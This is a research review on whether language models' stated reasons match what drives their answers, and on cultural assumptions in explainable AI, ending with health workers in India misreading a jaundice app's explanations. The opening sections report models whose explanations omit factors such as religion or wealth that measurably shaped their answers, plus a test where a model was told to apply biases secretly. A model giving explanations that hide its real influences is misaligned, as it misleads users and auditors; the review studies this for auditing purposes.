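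Even a fully faithful model wouldn't cite religion in every reversal, because some happen by chance. The reported significance implies roughly 350 reversals, in which case religion would account for at least a quarter of them, about twice the share in which Claude cited it.

Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.8 percentage points higher when the application suggested good English, and QwQ-32B offered more interviews to applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't mention languages. Both models rarely cited these factors. A follow-up test suggested that QwQ was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to the ability to speak another language.

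The method depends on the edited applications differing only as intended. A quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed factors, but some odd combinations remained, such as a Hindu applicant named Miguel Garcia. To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply biases either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 percent of the secret biases and never mislabeled an open one as secret. If a model leaves a factor out of its stated reasons, that doesn't show it is concealing the factor on purpose. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair.

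The seven models date from 2025 or earlier. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes other evidence that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but far from perfect. The result also depends on which text an auditor reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when experimenters slipped a hint about the answer into the prompt, 87.5 percent of the models' working notes acknowledged it, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers shown to users. These percentages are approximate because they come from keyword searches. On the same kind of test, *Lie to Me* (2026) found an overall faithfulness rate of 69.7 percent with one automatic method of judging and 82.6 percent with another.

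### Checking the reasons in a cultural audit

A rationale directly shows how a model presents a judgment, which is worth auditing in itself because users read it. Someone who asks about same-sex parents and receives a claim about "Arab culture" may take it as a fact about hundreds of millions of people. Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts separately judge whether an explanation contains errors, how well its evidence supports it, and how plausible they find it. Two experts who disagree about a custom can then still agree that the model's argument is poor. But even a well-argued explanation may have had no effect on the answer, so auditors need a separate test to find the answer's cause.

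Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure how much changing each part of a question alters a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite that part as an influence. They define faithfulness as the correlation between the two. In one ambiguous question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, and the model has to say who is incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. It nearly always answered "undetermined", citing the question's ambiguity, but often chose one of the men once the researchers removed the information about wealth. Similarly, a model that stays neutral about a religious custom might cite a lack of context even though the mention of religion made it cautious.

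For a cultural audit, a researcher could change Jordan to Denmark in a request for family advice and leave the rest alone. There are four possible results:

| | Explanation cites the country or its culture | Explanation doesn't cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | The explanation fits the measured effect | The explanation omits an influence |
| Answer stays the same | The explanation may overstate the influence | The test finds no influence |

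The researcher has to run each version many times, because GPT-4o gave opposite answers to the same Arabic question about parents. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the user's hobby, shows how much rewording alone affects the answer. CRaFT's data would allow a partial test, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek answered the same English questions under all three identities. However, CRaFT's scores don't compare those answers.

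Even when the answer and the explanation change together, the explanation may not have produced the answer, since the country could have influenced both separately. To test this, researchers can also edit the reasoning, for example by replacing "the family should decide" with "she should decide", and have the model continue from there. If its advice stays the same, that sentence probably had little influence. Interventions on activations, such as steering, can test causes inside the model.

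Tests that edit a cultural cue to see whether a model's answer and explanation change together should sometimes use a false cue. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) varied the country and the stated norm in 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. Stating a norm that contradicted the real one lowered three models' rate of culturally correct answers by 32 to 47 percentage points, even where naming the country alone had produced the right answer. A model that repeats a false Jordanian custom and changes its advice to match would pass such a test. Its explanation might be faithful, but it would show that the model relied on the prompt rather than on what it had learned about Jordan.

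## Does explainable AI assume a Western way of explaining?

An accurate explanation of why a model gave an answer may still not satisfy the reader. Most explanations of AI point to something inside the system, such as its confidence or the weight it gives to each input. Peters and Carman argue that such explanations probably suit Western users better than many others. They base this on psychological studies of how people explain each other's behavior.

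### How people explain each other's behavior

Psychologists distinguish dispositional explanations, which cite a person's character or attitudes, from situational ones, which cite the person's circumstances. If a driver shouts at a cyclist, "he's aggressive" is dispositional and "he's late for a funeral" is situational. Lee Ross argued that people rely too much on dispositions even when the situation is the more plausible cause, a tendency he called the fundamental attribution error.

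In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller tested whether this tendency depends on culture. She compared Americans with Hindus in India, including children and adults. According to the Goethe-Institut, the groups were comparable and the American one was in Chicago. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Culture* says that the participants explained everyday actions. For each group, Miller took the explanations that cited either the person or the situation and calculated the share that cited the person.

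Americans cited dispositions more often than Indians did, and the gap was larger among adults than among children, according to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*. *Cultural Differences*, a page of psychology notes, adds that the two groups hardly differed at ages eight and eleven. Older Americans cited dispositions more often, while older Indians cited situations more often, so people seem to learn these habits as they grow up in a culture.

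A lower proportion doesn't have to mean that people think less about character. Suppose an American group cites character 60 times and circumstances 40 times, which gives 0.6. An Indian group that also cites character 60 times but circumstances 90 times would score 0.4.

Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, compared American and Chinese explanations in three studies. American and Chinese students differed in what they saw as the causes of social events, but not of physical events. English-language newspapers attributed crimes to the offender's disposition more than Chinese-language newspapers did when covering the same crimes. In a survey about recent murders, American and Chinese respondents differed in how they weighed the killer's character against the circumstances, and in whether they thought different circumstances could have prevented the killings. The newspapers are useful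 evidence because their reporters weren't answering a psychologist's questions, although newspapers have their own conventions for reporting crime.

A 1999 review by Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan found that dispositional thinking is common across cultures, including in East Asia. East Asians tend to see character as easier to change than Westerners do, and they give more weight to context. They are therefore less likely to blame someone's character for behavior caused by the situation, as long as the situation is noticeable. If the same is true of explanations of AI, designers may need to add context for some users but wouldn't need to remove information about the system.

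### Doubts about the East-West contrast

People can explain behavior by more than disposition and situation. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior* (1997), Angeline Lillard gives the example of a woman jiggling her leg. An observer could attribute this to her nervous personality, her belief that jiggling will help her lose weight, a speech she is about to give, her mother-in-law, a spirit or three cups of coffee. Lillard said nobody knew how often people in different cultures used most of these explanations, because research had concentrated on traits and situations.

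She also points out that a situational explanation often implies something about the person. "She is about to give a speech" explains the jiggling only if speeches make her nervous.

The contrast also doesn't fit every country or topic. When 582 undergraduates in Malawi and Australia explained poverty in developing countries, the Malawians blamed the poor more, and circumstances less, than the Australians did. *Developing a Cultural Theory of Mind* describes how explanations of behavior vary by culture within the United States. Akaliyski and colleagues showed with their replacement for Hofstede's scores that even the usual ranking of countries from individualist to collectivist is partly wrong.

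Culture may also affect how much people use an explanation. In *Not That Important Why You Did It*, participants predicted how well offenders would reintegrate into society after punishment and rehabilitation. The perceived causes of the crimes influenced European Americans' predictions more than those of Asians and Asian Americans. A survey of which explanations people like would not measure this kind of difference.

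### The argument about AI

Peters and Carman call an explanation internalist if it cites states inside the agent or system, and externalist if it cites outside factors, such as roles, rules or circumstances. *Understanding AI outputs* (Carman and Peters, 2024) illustrates this with a driver who stops at a red light. The internalist explanation is that the driver believes the light is red and doesn't want to break the law. The externalist explanation is that the light is red and the rules require drivers to stop.

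The argument has four premises:

1. Explanations of AI for lay users mostly cite states inside the system, often using words such as "thinks" or "knows".
2. Many researchers defend this by saying that people in general expect explanations in terms of beliefs and desires.
3. In psychological studies, many people from collectivist cultures favored external factors when explaining behavior.
4. People probably want similar explanations for AI systems as for human behavior.

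If these claims are true, many people in collectivist cultures may find common designs less satisfying and trust them less. The argument does not cover programmers, who need to see a system's internal workings to fix it.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Of the 206 studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 183 (88.8 percent) focused on internalist explanations. Only seven (3.4 percent) considered external factors such as social rules, contexts or functions.

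To show what the alternative could look like, they rewrote four explanations from published studies. One comes from Wiski, a system that recommends exercises to learners. The original reads "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!", and the externalist version reads "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

These sentences differ in more than their focus. The second drops the word "thinks" and adds information about other users, so a learner might prefer it because it gives some evidence. In another pair, the externalist version instead removes information, replacing the system's confidence that its answer is correct with a statement of the system's task. Someone might dislike that version simply because it leaves out the confidence number. A fair experiment would keep the information the same in both versions and change only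 whether the explanation attributes it to the system or to something outside the system.

What counts as internal is also unclear. In Carman and Peters's example, a classifier "thinks" a patient has flu because of a fever, sore throat and headache. They classify this explanation as internalist, but the fever is a fact about the patient. The externalist version cites the same symptoms and adds that the classifier learned from diagnostic criteria. A list of the most important symptoms would be internalist if read as a report of the model's weights, but the patient might read it as an ordinary medical explanation.

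### Do people explain machines as they explain people?

The fourth premise has the least support, because the psychological studies were about people. None of the 206 studies compared how users respond to internalist and externalist explanations, and Peters and Carman say that they know of no data on whether people from individualist and collectivist cultures would respond differently. They conclude only that a difference is likely enough to be worth testing. (The next section covers experiments on how people from different cultures respond to AI explanations.)

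Morris and Peng's results could count against the premise. The American and Chinese students they studied saw different causes for social events but not for physical ones. If users see a loan-scoring program as a machine, they may explain its output as they would explain a car that won't start, and the cultural difference may not appear. It seems more likely to appear with a chatbot that has a name and speaks in the first person.

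Chen, Kim and colleagues at the Cognitive Tools Lab found in 2025 that portraying language models as machines, tools or companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. Culture may also affect how people see these systems. Peters and Carman cite a 2022 study by Van Brummelen and colleagues in which people from non-WEIRD countries emphasized that virtual agents are artificial, while those from WEIRD countries emphasized how humanlike the agents are. Someone who sees a system as plainly artificial might dislike the phrase "Wiski thinks" whether or not they attribute human behavior to circumstances.

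The wording of explanations could also cause problems. Some cultures have no close equivalent of English concepts such as "think" and "belief". Lillard reports that the Ilongot of the Philippines use the word *rinawa* for thought and feeling but also for health and life energy, and that they apply it to plants. According to research cited by Peters and Carman, people in parts of the Pacific are expected not to speculate publicly about what others are thinking. A designer could avoid these problems by removing "thinks" and "knows" while still reporting which inputs mattered most.

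The psychology research also studied a different kind of explanation from those AI systems give. Miller measured how often people cited personality or attitudes, but an AI explanation usually cites a confidence level or the reasons for one decision. People who think "he robbed the bank because he is greedy" focuses too much on character may not object to "the bank's model rejected the loan because it gave a lot of weight to debt."

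The psychological studies therefore weaken researchers' justifications for their designs more than they predict how users will respond. A designer can't defend "Wiski thinks" by claiming that everyone explains behavior mainly by inner states, because the studies found that many people don't. But the studies don't show that a farmer in India would understand a crop recommendation better, or trust it more, if the explanation cited rules instead of the model's confidence.

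Users may also prefer a different explanation from the one they need. One of the rewritten explanations replaces a decision tree with the statement that classification rules led to the output. A rejected loan applicant could use a decision tree to see what to change, but the statement that there are rules would not help. An externalist explanation would have to name the rule, such as a legal limit on debt, to be equally useful.

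Cultures may also differ in more than whether their explanations favor internal or external factors. *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) describes East Asians as more holistic, attending to the whole situation, and Westerners as more analytic, focusing on an object and applying rules to it. Peters and Carman suggest that this could affect whether users prefer explanations based on rules or on similar examples. They also cite a study in which Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations than American participants did. These differences could be easier to design for, since a system can let users choose between a short and a long explanation.

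### Whom researchers tested

To find out whether researchers had considered culture, Peters and Carman searched three databases in July 2022 for studies in which people judged AI explanations. They included studies published since January 2012 with at least six participants. Both classified every paper independently, agreed on most classifications and resolved the rest by discussion.

Of the 206 papers, 193 (93.7 percent) showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit how widely their results apply. Ninety-nine (48.1 percent) did not say which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3 percent) had only WEIRD participants. Participants came from the United States in 53 papers, the United Kingdom in 13 and China in five.

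The 81.3 percent covers only the papers that named a country. Of all 206 papers, 87 (42 percent) are known to have had only WEIRD participants. If every paper that named no country also had only WEIRD participants, the share would be 90 percent. The true figure is between these, probably toward the upper end, because nearly a third of all the papers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where most workers are American.

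Peters and Carman also checked whether the 107 papers limited their conclusions to the people they had studied. The table shows the results by type of sample.

| Participants | Limited conclusions | Broader conclusions | Share with broader conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 72% |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| All | 32 | 75 | 70% |

Researchers with only non-WEIRD participants also overgeneralized in more than half of their papers, although nine papers are too few for a firm comparison. The bias toward the West comes mostly from how many of the samples are Western.

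The 70 percent figure also depends on a strict rule. A single broad claim about the results classified a paper as overgeneralizing, even if the paper limited its conclusions elsewhere. One paper was counted for its claim that users "are more interested" in solutions to errors than in why the errors happened. The restricted version Peters and Carman suggest only changes "are" to "were". Many researchers use the present tense out of habit, and readers can check the methods section to see who took part.

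Two researchers from outside the project applied the same rule to a quarter of the papers and mostly agreed with the original classifications. This shows that the rule is reliable, but not that it measures what researchers believe about people they didn't test. Peters and Carman defend the rule by pointing out that authors usually revise a paper several times and could have corrected a broad claim. They accept that a generalization from Western participants may be true, but call these conclusions hasty because the papers gave no reason to expect other people to respond the same way.

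The figure for awareness is better evidence of neglect, since one sentence about culture in the limitations section could have changed a paper's classification. Some researchers may have known about cultural differences without mentioning them, but their readers would still have had no warning.

Literature reviews did little to correct the problem. Peters and Carman examined 34 reviews of user studies and found that 28 didn't mention that explanatory needs might vary with culture. Only two commented on the shortage of non-Western participants. Claims that went beyond any particular sample appeared in 28 of the 34 reviews, including one that warned against overgeneralizing but then made broad claims about "people".

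Peters and Carman acknowledge that they may have missed many Chinese studies because they searched only for publications in English, and that they used country as a proxy for culture because most papers gave nothing better. They suggest that future studies stop dividing people into individualists and collectivists and ask more openly which explanations satisfy which users and for what purpose.

### Has sampling improved since 2022?

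No later audit seems to repeat these counts for studies published after July 2022. The closest is *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems, such as those that suggest films or products. It covers studies from 2017 to 2022, so it can't show whether sampling has improved since.

The review by Wardatzky and colleagues supports the earlier findings in one area of explainable AI. Only 74 of the 158 studies reported where their participants lived. Wardatzky and colleagues could identify the country of 7,646 participants, of whom 3,381 (44 percent) lived in the United States and 967 in Japan, the next most common country. Few participants lived in Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe or Southeast Asia. Only one study tested whether location affected how people responded to explanations.

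Neighboring fields had a similar imbalance. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites audits of CHI, a major conference on how people interact with computers, and FAccT, a major conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems. The audits found that 73 percent of CHI papers (2016–2020) and 84 percent of FAccT papers (2018–2022) focused on Western populations.

Some recent researchers acknowledge the limits of their samples. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a November study of parole decisions, tested only people in the United States and warns that people in other political and geographic contexts may respond differently to its visual explanations. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a September study of attitudes to automated decisions, states that its participants are WEIRD. Such statements may be more common than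 in 2022, but two papers can't show a trend, and neither had a more diverse sample.

Researchers can test people in many countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) recruited 1,100 people around the world, though it studied chatbots rather than explanations. The researchers had to drop a planned Chinese sample because people in China couldn't use the AI model.

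Peters and Carman recommend that researchers work with colleagues and participants from different cultures, report participants' backgrounds, and write "US users" instead of "users" if they tested only US users. Researchers who expect their results to apply more widely should explain why. These steps take little effort, and the change in wording would make a paper's limits clear even to someone who reads only the abstract. But if researchers followed only the advice on wording, they would describe their narrow samples more accurately without learning anything about other users.

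They also recommend recruiting through Prolific or LabintheWild, a platform built to reach people outside WEIRD countries, instead of Mechanical Turk. Online platforms still reach only people with internet access, and Wardatzky and colleagues cite research showing that crowdsourcing platforms are less diverse than advertised. A later section covers Okolo's work with communities in the Global South, which takes a different approach.

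The most useful recommendation is to measure several aspects of each participant's culture, such as nationality, home language, ethnic background and individualism, and then test which best predicts how they respond to an explanation. This could show that language matters more than individualism. Such a test would need large samples, because these aspects are often correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, 81 of which had fewer than 100 participants.

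## Do cultural differences change how people respond to AI explanations?

Testing whether culture affects responses to AI explanations requires varying both the explanation and the participants' culture. *The Influence of Content and Explainability* (Said, Kang and Potinteu) did this with ExplainitAI, a GPT-4-based chatbot, and 297 people in Germany and South Korea.

### A chatbot in two countries

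ExplainitAI gave people information on topics including migration, health and entertainment. The researchers used quotas to recruit Korean and German participants and varied one aspect of the chatbot's explainability, which they call "contextual information". Korean participants trusted AI more than German participants did, reported better experiences with it and were more inclined to see it as an opportunity. Participants also trusted AI less on controversial topics, such as migration, than on health or entertainment. These effects of country and topic don't show that the explanation made a difference.

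In their abstract, Said and colleagues report that the contextual information had no overall effect. They also report an interaction between country, topic and explanation, but don't give its direction. The information might have raised Germans' trust on migration and left Koreans' trust unchanged, or the reverse. They still recommend designing AI systems that adapt to culture, although a designer couldn't tell from these results what to adapt.

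Background information about a chatbot doesn't always affect trust. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues studied how 508 people responded to a chatbot that gave information on nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about the chatbot's uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

### Trust before any explanation

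People who already trust AI will probably rate its explanations more highly, so a higher rating in South Korea wouldn't show that an explanation worked better there.

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) found that trust differed between countries, but they did not test explanations. They compared 302 people in India with 351 in OECD countries, mostly in Europe and North America. Participants operated simulated drones in rescue or counter-terrorism missions. In some missions an AI system advised them, and in others a human expert either advised them or made a decision they could overrule. They had 30 seconds for each choice.

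On a questionnaire about the experts' reliability and ability, the OECD participants rated the AI 5.66 on average and the human 5.14, while the Indian participants rated the AI 5.22 and the human 5.46. The OECD participants thus rated the AI 0.44 points higher than the Indian participants did, even though it didn't explain its advice. If it had, and the researchers had asked only about the AI, they might have concluded from the same gap that the explanation suited Western users better.

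Some of this gap may not be cultural. The Indian participants were older than the OECD participants (35 versus 25 on average), and a smaller share were women (24 versus 58 percent). Adjusting for these and other characteristics didn't remove the difference in trust. But the OECD participants all came from the recruitment platform Prolific and the Indian participants from Mechanical Turk, so no adjustment could separate the effect of the platform from that of the country.

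Researchers have to measure the starting level of trust in the system they are testing, rather than subtract a fixed level for each country. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Indian participants rated a humanoid robot called Pepper higher than Americans and Germans did on trust, expertise and reliability. Indians therefore gave higher ratings than Westerners to one system and lower ratings to another.

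### Comparing changes instead of ratings

The test that is needed compares how much an explanation changes people's ratings in each country:

interaction = (K₁ − K₀) − (G₁ − G₀)

Suppose adding an explanation raises the average trust rating from 5.5 to 5.7 among Koreans and from 4.5 to 5.1 among Germans. Koreans still give the higher rating, but the explanation has a larger effect in Germany. The interaction is the Korean increase minus the German increase, or 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. To test Peters and Carman's prediction, a researcher would compare internalist and externalist wording instead of an explanation and no explanation.

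Even an interaction can mislead if one group starts near the top of the scale. People who already rate their trust at 6.5 out of 7 can't raise it by a full point, however good the explanation is.

Detecting whether an explanation's effect differs between countries also requires a large sample. Suppose 297 people are divided evenly between two countries and two versions of an explanation, and each person sees one version. The experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations between the effects in the two countries, which is larger than the typical effect of an explanation. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between two equal groups. Unless an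 explanation lowers trust in one country, its effects in the two countries would usually differ by less than 0.4. Showing each person several versions would make the experiment more sensitive.

### Goals, beliefs and thinking styles

Another approach is to measure how holistically or analytically each person thinks. Psychologists associate the holistic style with East Asia and the analytic style with the West. In *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) asked whether holistic and analytic thinkers prefer different explanations.

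One study examined software agents that store beliefs about their surroundings, goals to achieve, and the plan they are carrying out. Such an agent can explain an action by citing either a goal or a belief. For example, a robot might say it is preparing a meal to feed the user, which is a goal, or because it is close to mealtime, which is a belief. Across four scenarios, about diabetes, firefighting, making pancakes, and shopping, holistic thinkers tended to prefer explanations that cited goals, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer explanations that cited beliefs.

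This result is not obvious, because a belief often describes the circumstances and so might seem better suited to people who attend to context. Preferences also varied with gender, religious belief, education level, some fields of study and support for political parties. Some combinations of these factors seemed to matter too, but the researchers warn that those results are unreliable because too few people were in each group.

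The same researchers, Kopecka, Such and Luck, then ran a preregistered study of a household robot with 468 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*. Each participant saw 28 robot actions, each with one explanation. Seven explanations cited a belief, seven cited a goal, seven cited both, and seven only restated the action. Participants rated how useful each explanation was for understanding what the robot had done, on a scale from 1 to 7.

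For each type of explanation, a participant's seven ratings add up to a score between 7 and 49. The median score was 42 for explanations that combined a goal and a belief, 38 for beliefs alone, 36 for goals alone and 20 for restatements. About 64 percent of participants scored the combination highest or tied for highest. The combination also contained the most information, so participants may have liked the extra detail rather than the combination itself.

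The table shows how much each type's score changed with a one-point increase in each of three characteristics of the participants, holding their other measured characteristics constant. The last two characteristics are parts of holistic thinking.

| Characteristic | Belief | Goal | Both | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude toward the robot | 0.92 | 1.43 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Seeing causes in how people and surroundings interact | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.64 | −0.84 |
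| Attending to the whole scene | −0.09 | 0.21 | −0.12 | 1.09 |

People who liked the robot gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, even to restatements that explained nothing. Differences in trust between countries create the same problem, but here it arose within one country. Kopecka and colleagues tried to correct for it by subtracting each person's restatement score from their other three scores. After this correction, a positive attitude no longer had a significant effect.

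The correction can make a characteristic seem to matter only because of how people rated the restatements. After the correction, people who attend to the whole scene seem to value belief explanations 1.17 points less, but 1.09 of those points come from their higher ratings of restatements. Anxiety about the robot also appears to lower the value of explanations, and at least 70 percent of that effect comes from ratings of restatements.

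The correction also can't change the difference between belief and goal explanations, since it subtracts the same number from both. The paper reports that beliefs scored significantly higher than goals after the correction but not before. The change in significance must come from the statistical test, which compared three types of explanation instead of four.

The robot study gives little support for the earlier link between holistic thinking and goals. People who attend to the whole scene leaned slightly toward goals over beliefs (by 0.30 points), but people who see causes in interactions leaned slightly toward beliefs (by 0.33). The clearest finding about holistic thinking is that people who see causes in interactions valued explanations with both a goal and a belief more highly. If such explanations suit most people, designers may not need to choose between goals and beliefs based on a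 user's thinking style.

The results also don't show whether people prefer internalist or externalist explanations. For the robot that prepared a meal, the belief explanation was "It was close to a usual mealtime." The researchers count this as a mental state of the robot, but a participant could easily read it as a fact about the time of day.

Both studies are about differences between individuals. A British holistic thinker and a Korean one may want different explanations for reasons other than their thinking style. The researchers warn against applying the robot results outside the UK. They describe the robot study as part of a wider cross-cultural project, but as of January 2026, Kopecka's publication list includes no comparison between countries.

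### Is nationality the most important difference?

Ahn et al. (2025) asked 698 people in the United States to judge six types of explanation in six scenarios, including one in which AI screening led to a loan rejection. They treat people's opinion of an explanation as depending on the explanation itself, the situation and personal traits such as decision-making style. Because the study covered only one country, it can't show whether these factors matter more than nationality.

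The comparison between India and the OECD countries provides indirect evidence about trust. Ratings of the AI's capability varied mostly among people in the same group, and whether a participant was in the Indian or the OECD group accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation. The researchers' model of capability ratings for both the AI and the human explained just 12 percent of the variation, even with age, gender, education and several attitudes included.

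Nationality made more difference to how participants assigned responsibility. The Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility for the outcome at 4.49 out of 7, compared with 2.60 for the OECD participants. The Indian participants also held the AI's programmers and sellers more responsible. This doesn't fully fit the idea that people in collectivist cultures look outside the agent for causes, because the Indian participants assigned more responsibility to the system itself as well as to the people behind it.

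A system's appearance can also change what explanations people expect. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that the more human a robot looked, the more people expected explanations that cite mental capacities such as perception, desire and thinking. Giving a chatbot a face may therefore lead people in any country to expect more internalist explanations. If an experiment used a humanlike robot in Japan and a plain text box in Germany, researchers could mistake this effect for a cultural one.

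Who built a system may affect people's trust more than the system's explanations do. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that showed their carbon footprints. They appreciated the detailed explanations of its calculations, but the detail barely changed their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers, not a for-profit company, had made it. If people in one country trust universities more than people in another do, an experiment could find a national difference unrelated to how people explain behavior.

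To compare nationality with individual and situational differences, researchers would have to include them all in one experiment. They could then calculate how much each changes the *effect* of an explanation. A factor such as affinity for technology might strongly predict trust in AI but make no difference to which explanation works best.

### Liking, trusting, understanding and relying

A cultural difference in one response to AI explanations doesn't imply a difference in others. Users may prefer an explanation because it is short, trust the system more after reading it, understand the system well enough to predict what it will do, or rely on the system correctly by accepting its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. An explanation can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another.

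People can also feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to visual explanations of an AI system. People's ratings of their own understanding and trust rose, and trust rose more among those whose sense of understanding rose more. These ratings don't measure whether people read the explanations correctly, and the next section describes health workers who misread theirs.

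*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured how well participants understood the model and how much their behavior showed trust in it. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with feature importance scores, a point counterfactual (a single value that would have changed the prediction), or an interval counterfactual (a range of such values). Only interval counterfactuals improved both understanding and trust compared with no explanation.

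Trust also didn't match reliance in the drone experiment. OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human expert, and Indian participants thought the opposite, but neither group followed the AI's advice more or less often than the human's. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would have wrongly predicted a cultural difference in behavior. The experiment couldn't measure whether participants relied on the advice correctly, because they chose between a safer option and one with a higher expected benefit, and neither was clearly right.

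When there is a right answer, researchers can measure correct reliance with two numbers, both of which *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses. They apply when the user's initial answer differs from the AI's:

- Relative positive AI reliance is how often users switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative positive self-reliance is how often users keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

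Suppose users in country A switch to the AI's advice 90 percent of the time when it is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. Users in country B switch 60 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent when it is wrong. Country A scores 0.9 for switching when the AI is right and 0.2 for not switching when it is wrong, and country B scores 0.6 and 0.8. People in country A rely on the AI more, but people in country B are much better at telling its good advice from its bad.

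The same explanation could therefore help in one country and do harm in another. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people rely too much on AI when it gives them written arguments for its answer. It proposes showing such arguments when a user's trust is low, so that the user doesn't dismiss good advice. The proposal is about individual users, but it suggests that an explanation might correct excessive distrust in country B and worsen excessive trust in country A.

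All of this assumes that people read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that many participants in an online study spent little time on them. Participants who skip an explanation may still rate it, and their ratings would then mostly reflect what they already thought of AI.

The table shows what each of the main studies compared and measured.

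| Study | Countries compared | Explanations compared | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said and colleagues | Germany and South Korea | Varied contextual information | Self-rated trust, user experience, seeing AI as an opportunity |
| Kopecka and colleagues, four scenarios | None | Goal or belief | Preference |
| Kopecka and colleagues, household robot | None | Goal, belief, both or a restatement | Self-rated usefulness for understanding |
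| Ahn et al. | None | Six types | Opinions of the explanations |
| Agrawal and colleagues | India and OECD countries | None | Self-rated trust, responsibility, following advice |

Only the ExplainitAI experiment compared countries as well as explanations, and it measured what people said about AI. None of the five studies tested whether people understood a system correctly or relied on it at the right times.

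### A planned experiment in four regions

In *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (March 2026), the Worldwide Universities Network announced an experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America. Universities in Indonesia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada will oversee it. One group will use a version of ChatGPT that shows how confident it is and why it gave an answer, and the other will use the standard version. Both groups will ask for help with health, education and mental health, such as understanding medical test results or choosing a study program. The announcement contains no results.

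The design addresses some problems in earlier work. Participants will report their trust before and after using the chatbot, and every region will have a group without explanations, so the researchers can compare changes in trust instead of final ratings. But the new version combines several features. If it works better in Indonesia than in the Netherlands, the researchers won't know whether the confidence level, the reasons or the visual design made the difference. The experiment also won't compare internalist and externalist explanations.

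WUN wants to know whether explanations help people trust AI when they should and question it when they shouldn't. The planned questionnaires measure trust, understanding, confidence and the intention to use AI, but not whether a person's trust was justified. The researchers could adapt the medical task to test this by putting errors into some of the chatbot's accounts of the test results and checking whether people in each region catch more of the errors when they have an explanation.

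## How are explanations designed with and for particular communities?

Comparing countries can show where an explanation works badly, but a designer also needs to know how people misread it and what would help. Much of the detailed evidence comes from community health workers in rural India, local women with a few weeks of medical training who visit families at home. Nearly a million of them work as Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, and developers increasingly build AI tools for them.

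### A jaundice app in Uttar Pradesh

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 health workers, all women, with 14 years' experience on average. Thirteen had finished middle school, 15 had finished high school and seven had degrees. Most had never heard of AI. Each worker used a tablet to photograph a life-size doll that the researchers had colored yellow. The app then reported that the baby had jaundice, rated its severity and explained the prediction. The researchers had drawn the predictions and explanations in advance, so no model was running.

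The explanations imitated two common methods. LIME highlights the areas of an image that most support the prediction. SHAP gives each area a positive or negative number for its contribution, and the version used here included three copies of the photograph, one each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice. The highlights followed Kramer's rule, a clinical guide to how jaundice spreads down the body as it worsens. Yellow palms and soles, for example, indicate a severe case.

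Staff at a local partner organization warned that health workers would read red as danger, so the researchers used yellow for areas that supported the prediction and gray or green for the rest. They also translated the text into Hindi, but the workers still misread nearly every part of the screen.

| On the screen | Intended meaning | How some workers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow patches | Areas that supported the prediction | Parts of the body that have jaundice |
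| A gray face | An area that counted for less | A baby with darker skin |
| Three labeled copies of the photograph | Evidence for each possible severity | One baby falling ill, improving and relapsing |
| Copies of different sizes | More or less confidence | Children of different ages |
| 95% | The model's confidence | A body temperature in Fahrenheit |
| −0.000010 | A tiny negative contribution | 10 |

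Only one of the 35 could use the color bar to interpret the picture. The researchers' change of color probably added to the confusion, because jaundice turns skin yellow and yellow now also marked the areas that influenced the model's prediction. Reading the patches as symptoms was nearly right in this case, since the researchers had placed them according to a clinical rule. With a real model, the same reading could be a serious mistake, because the prediction might have depended on the lighting or a yellow blanket.

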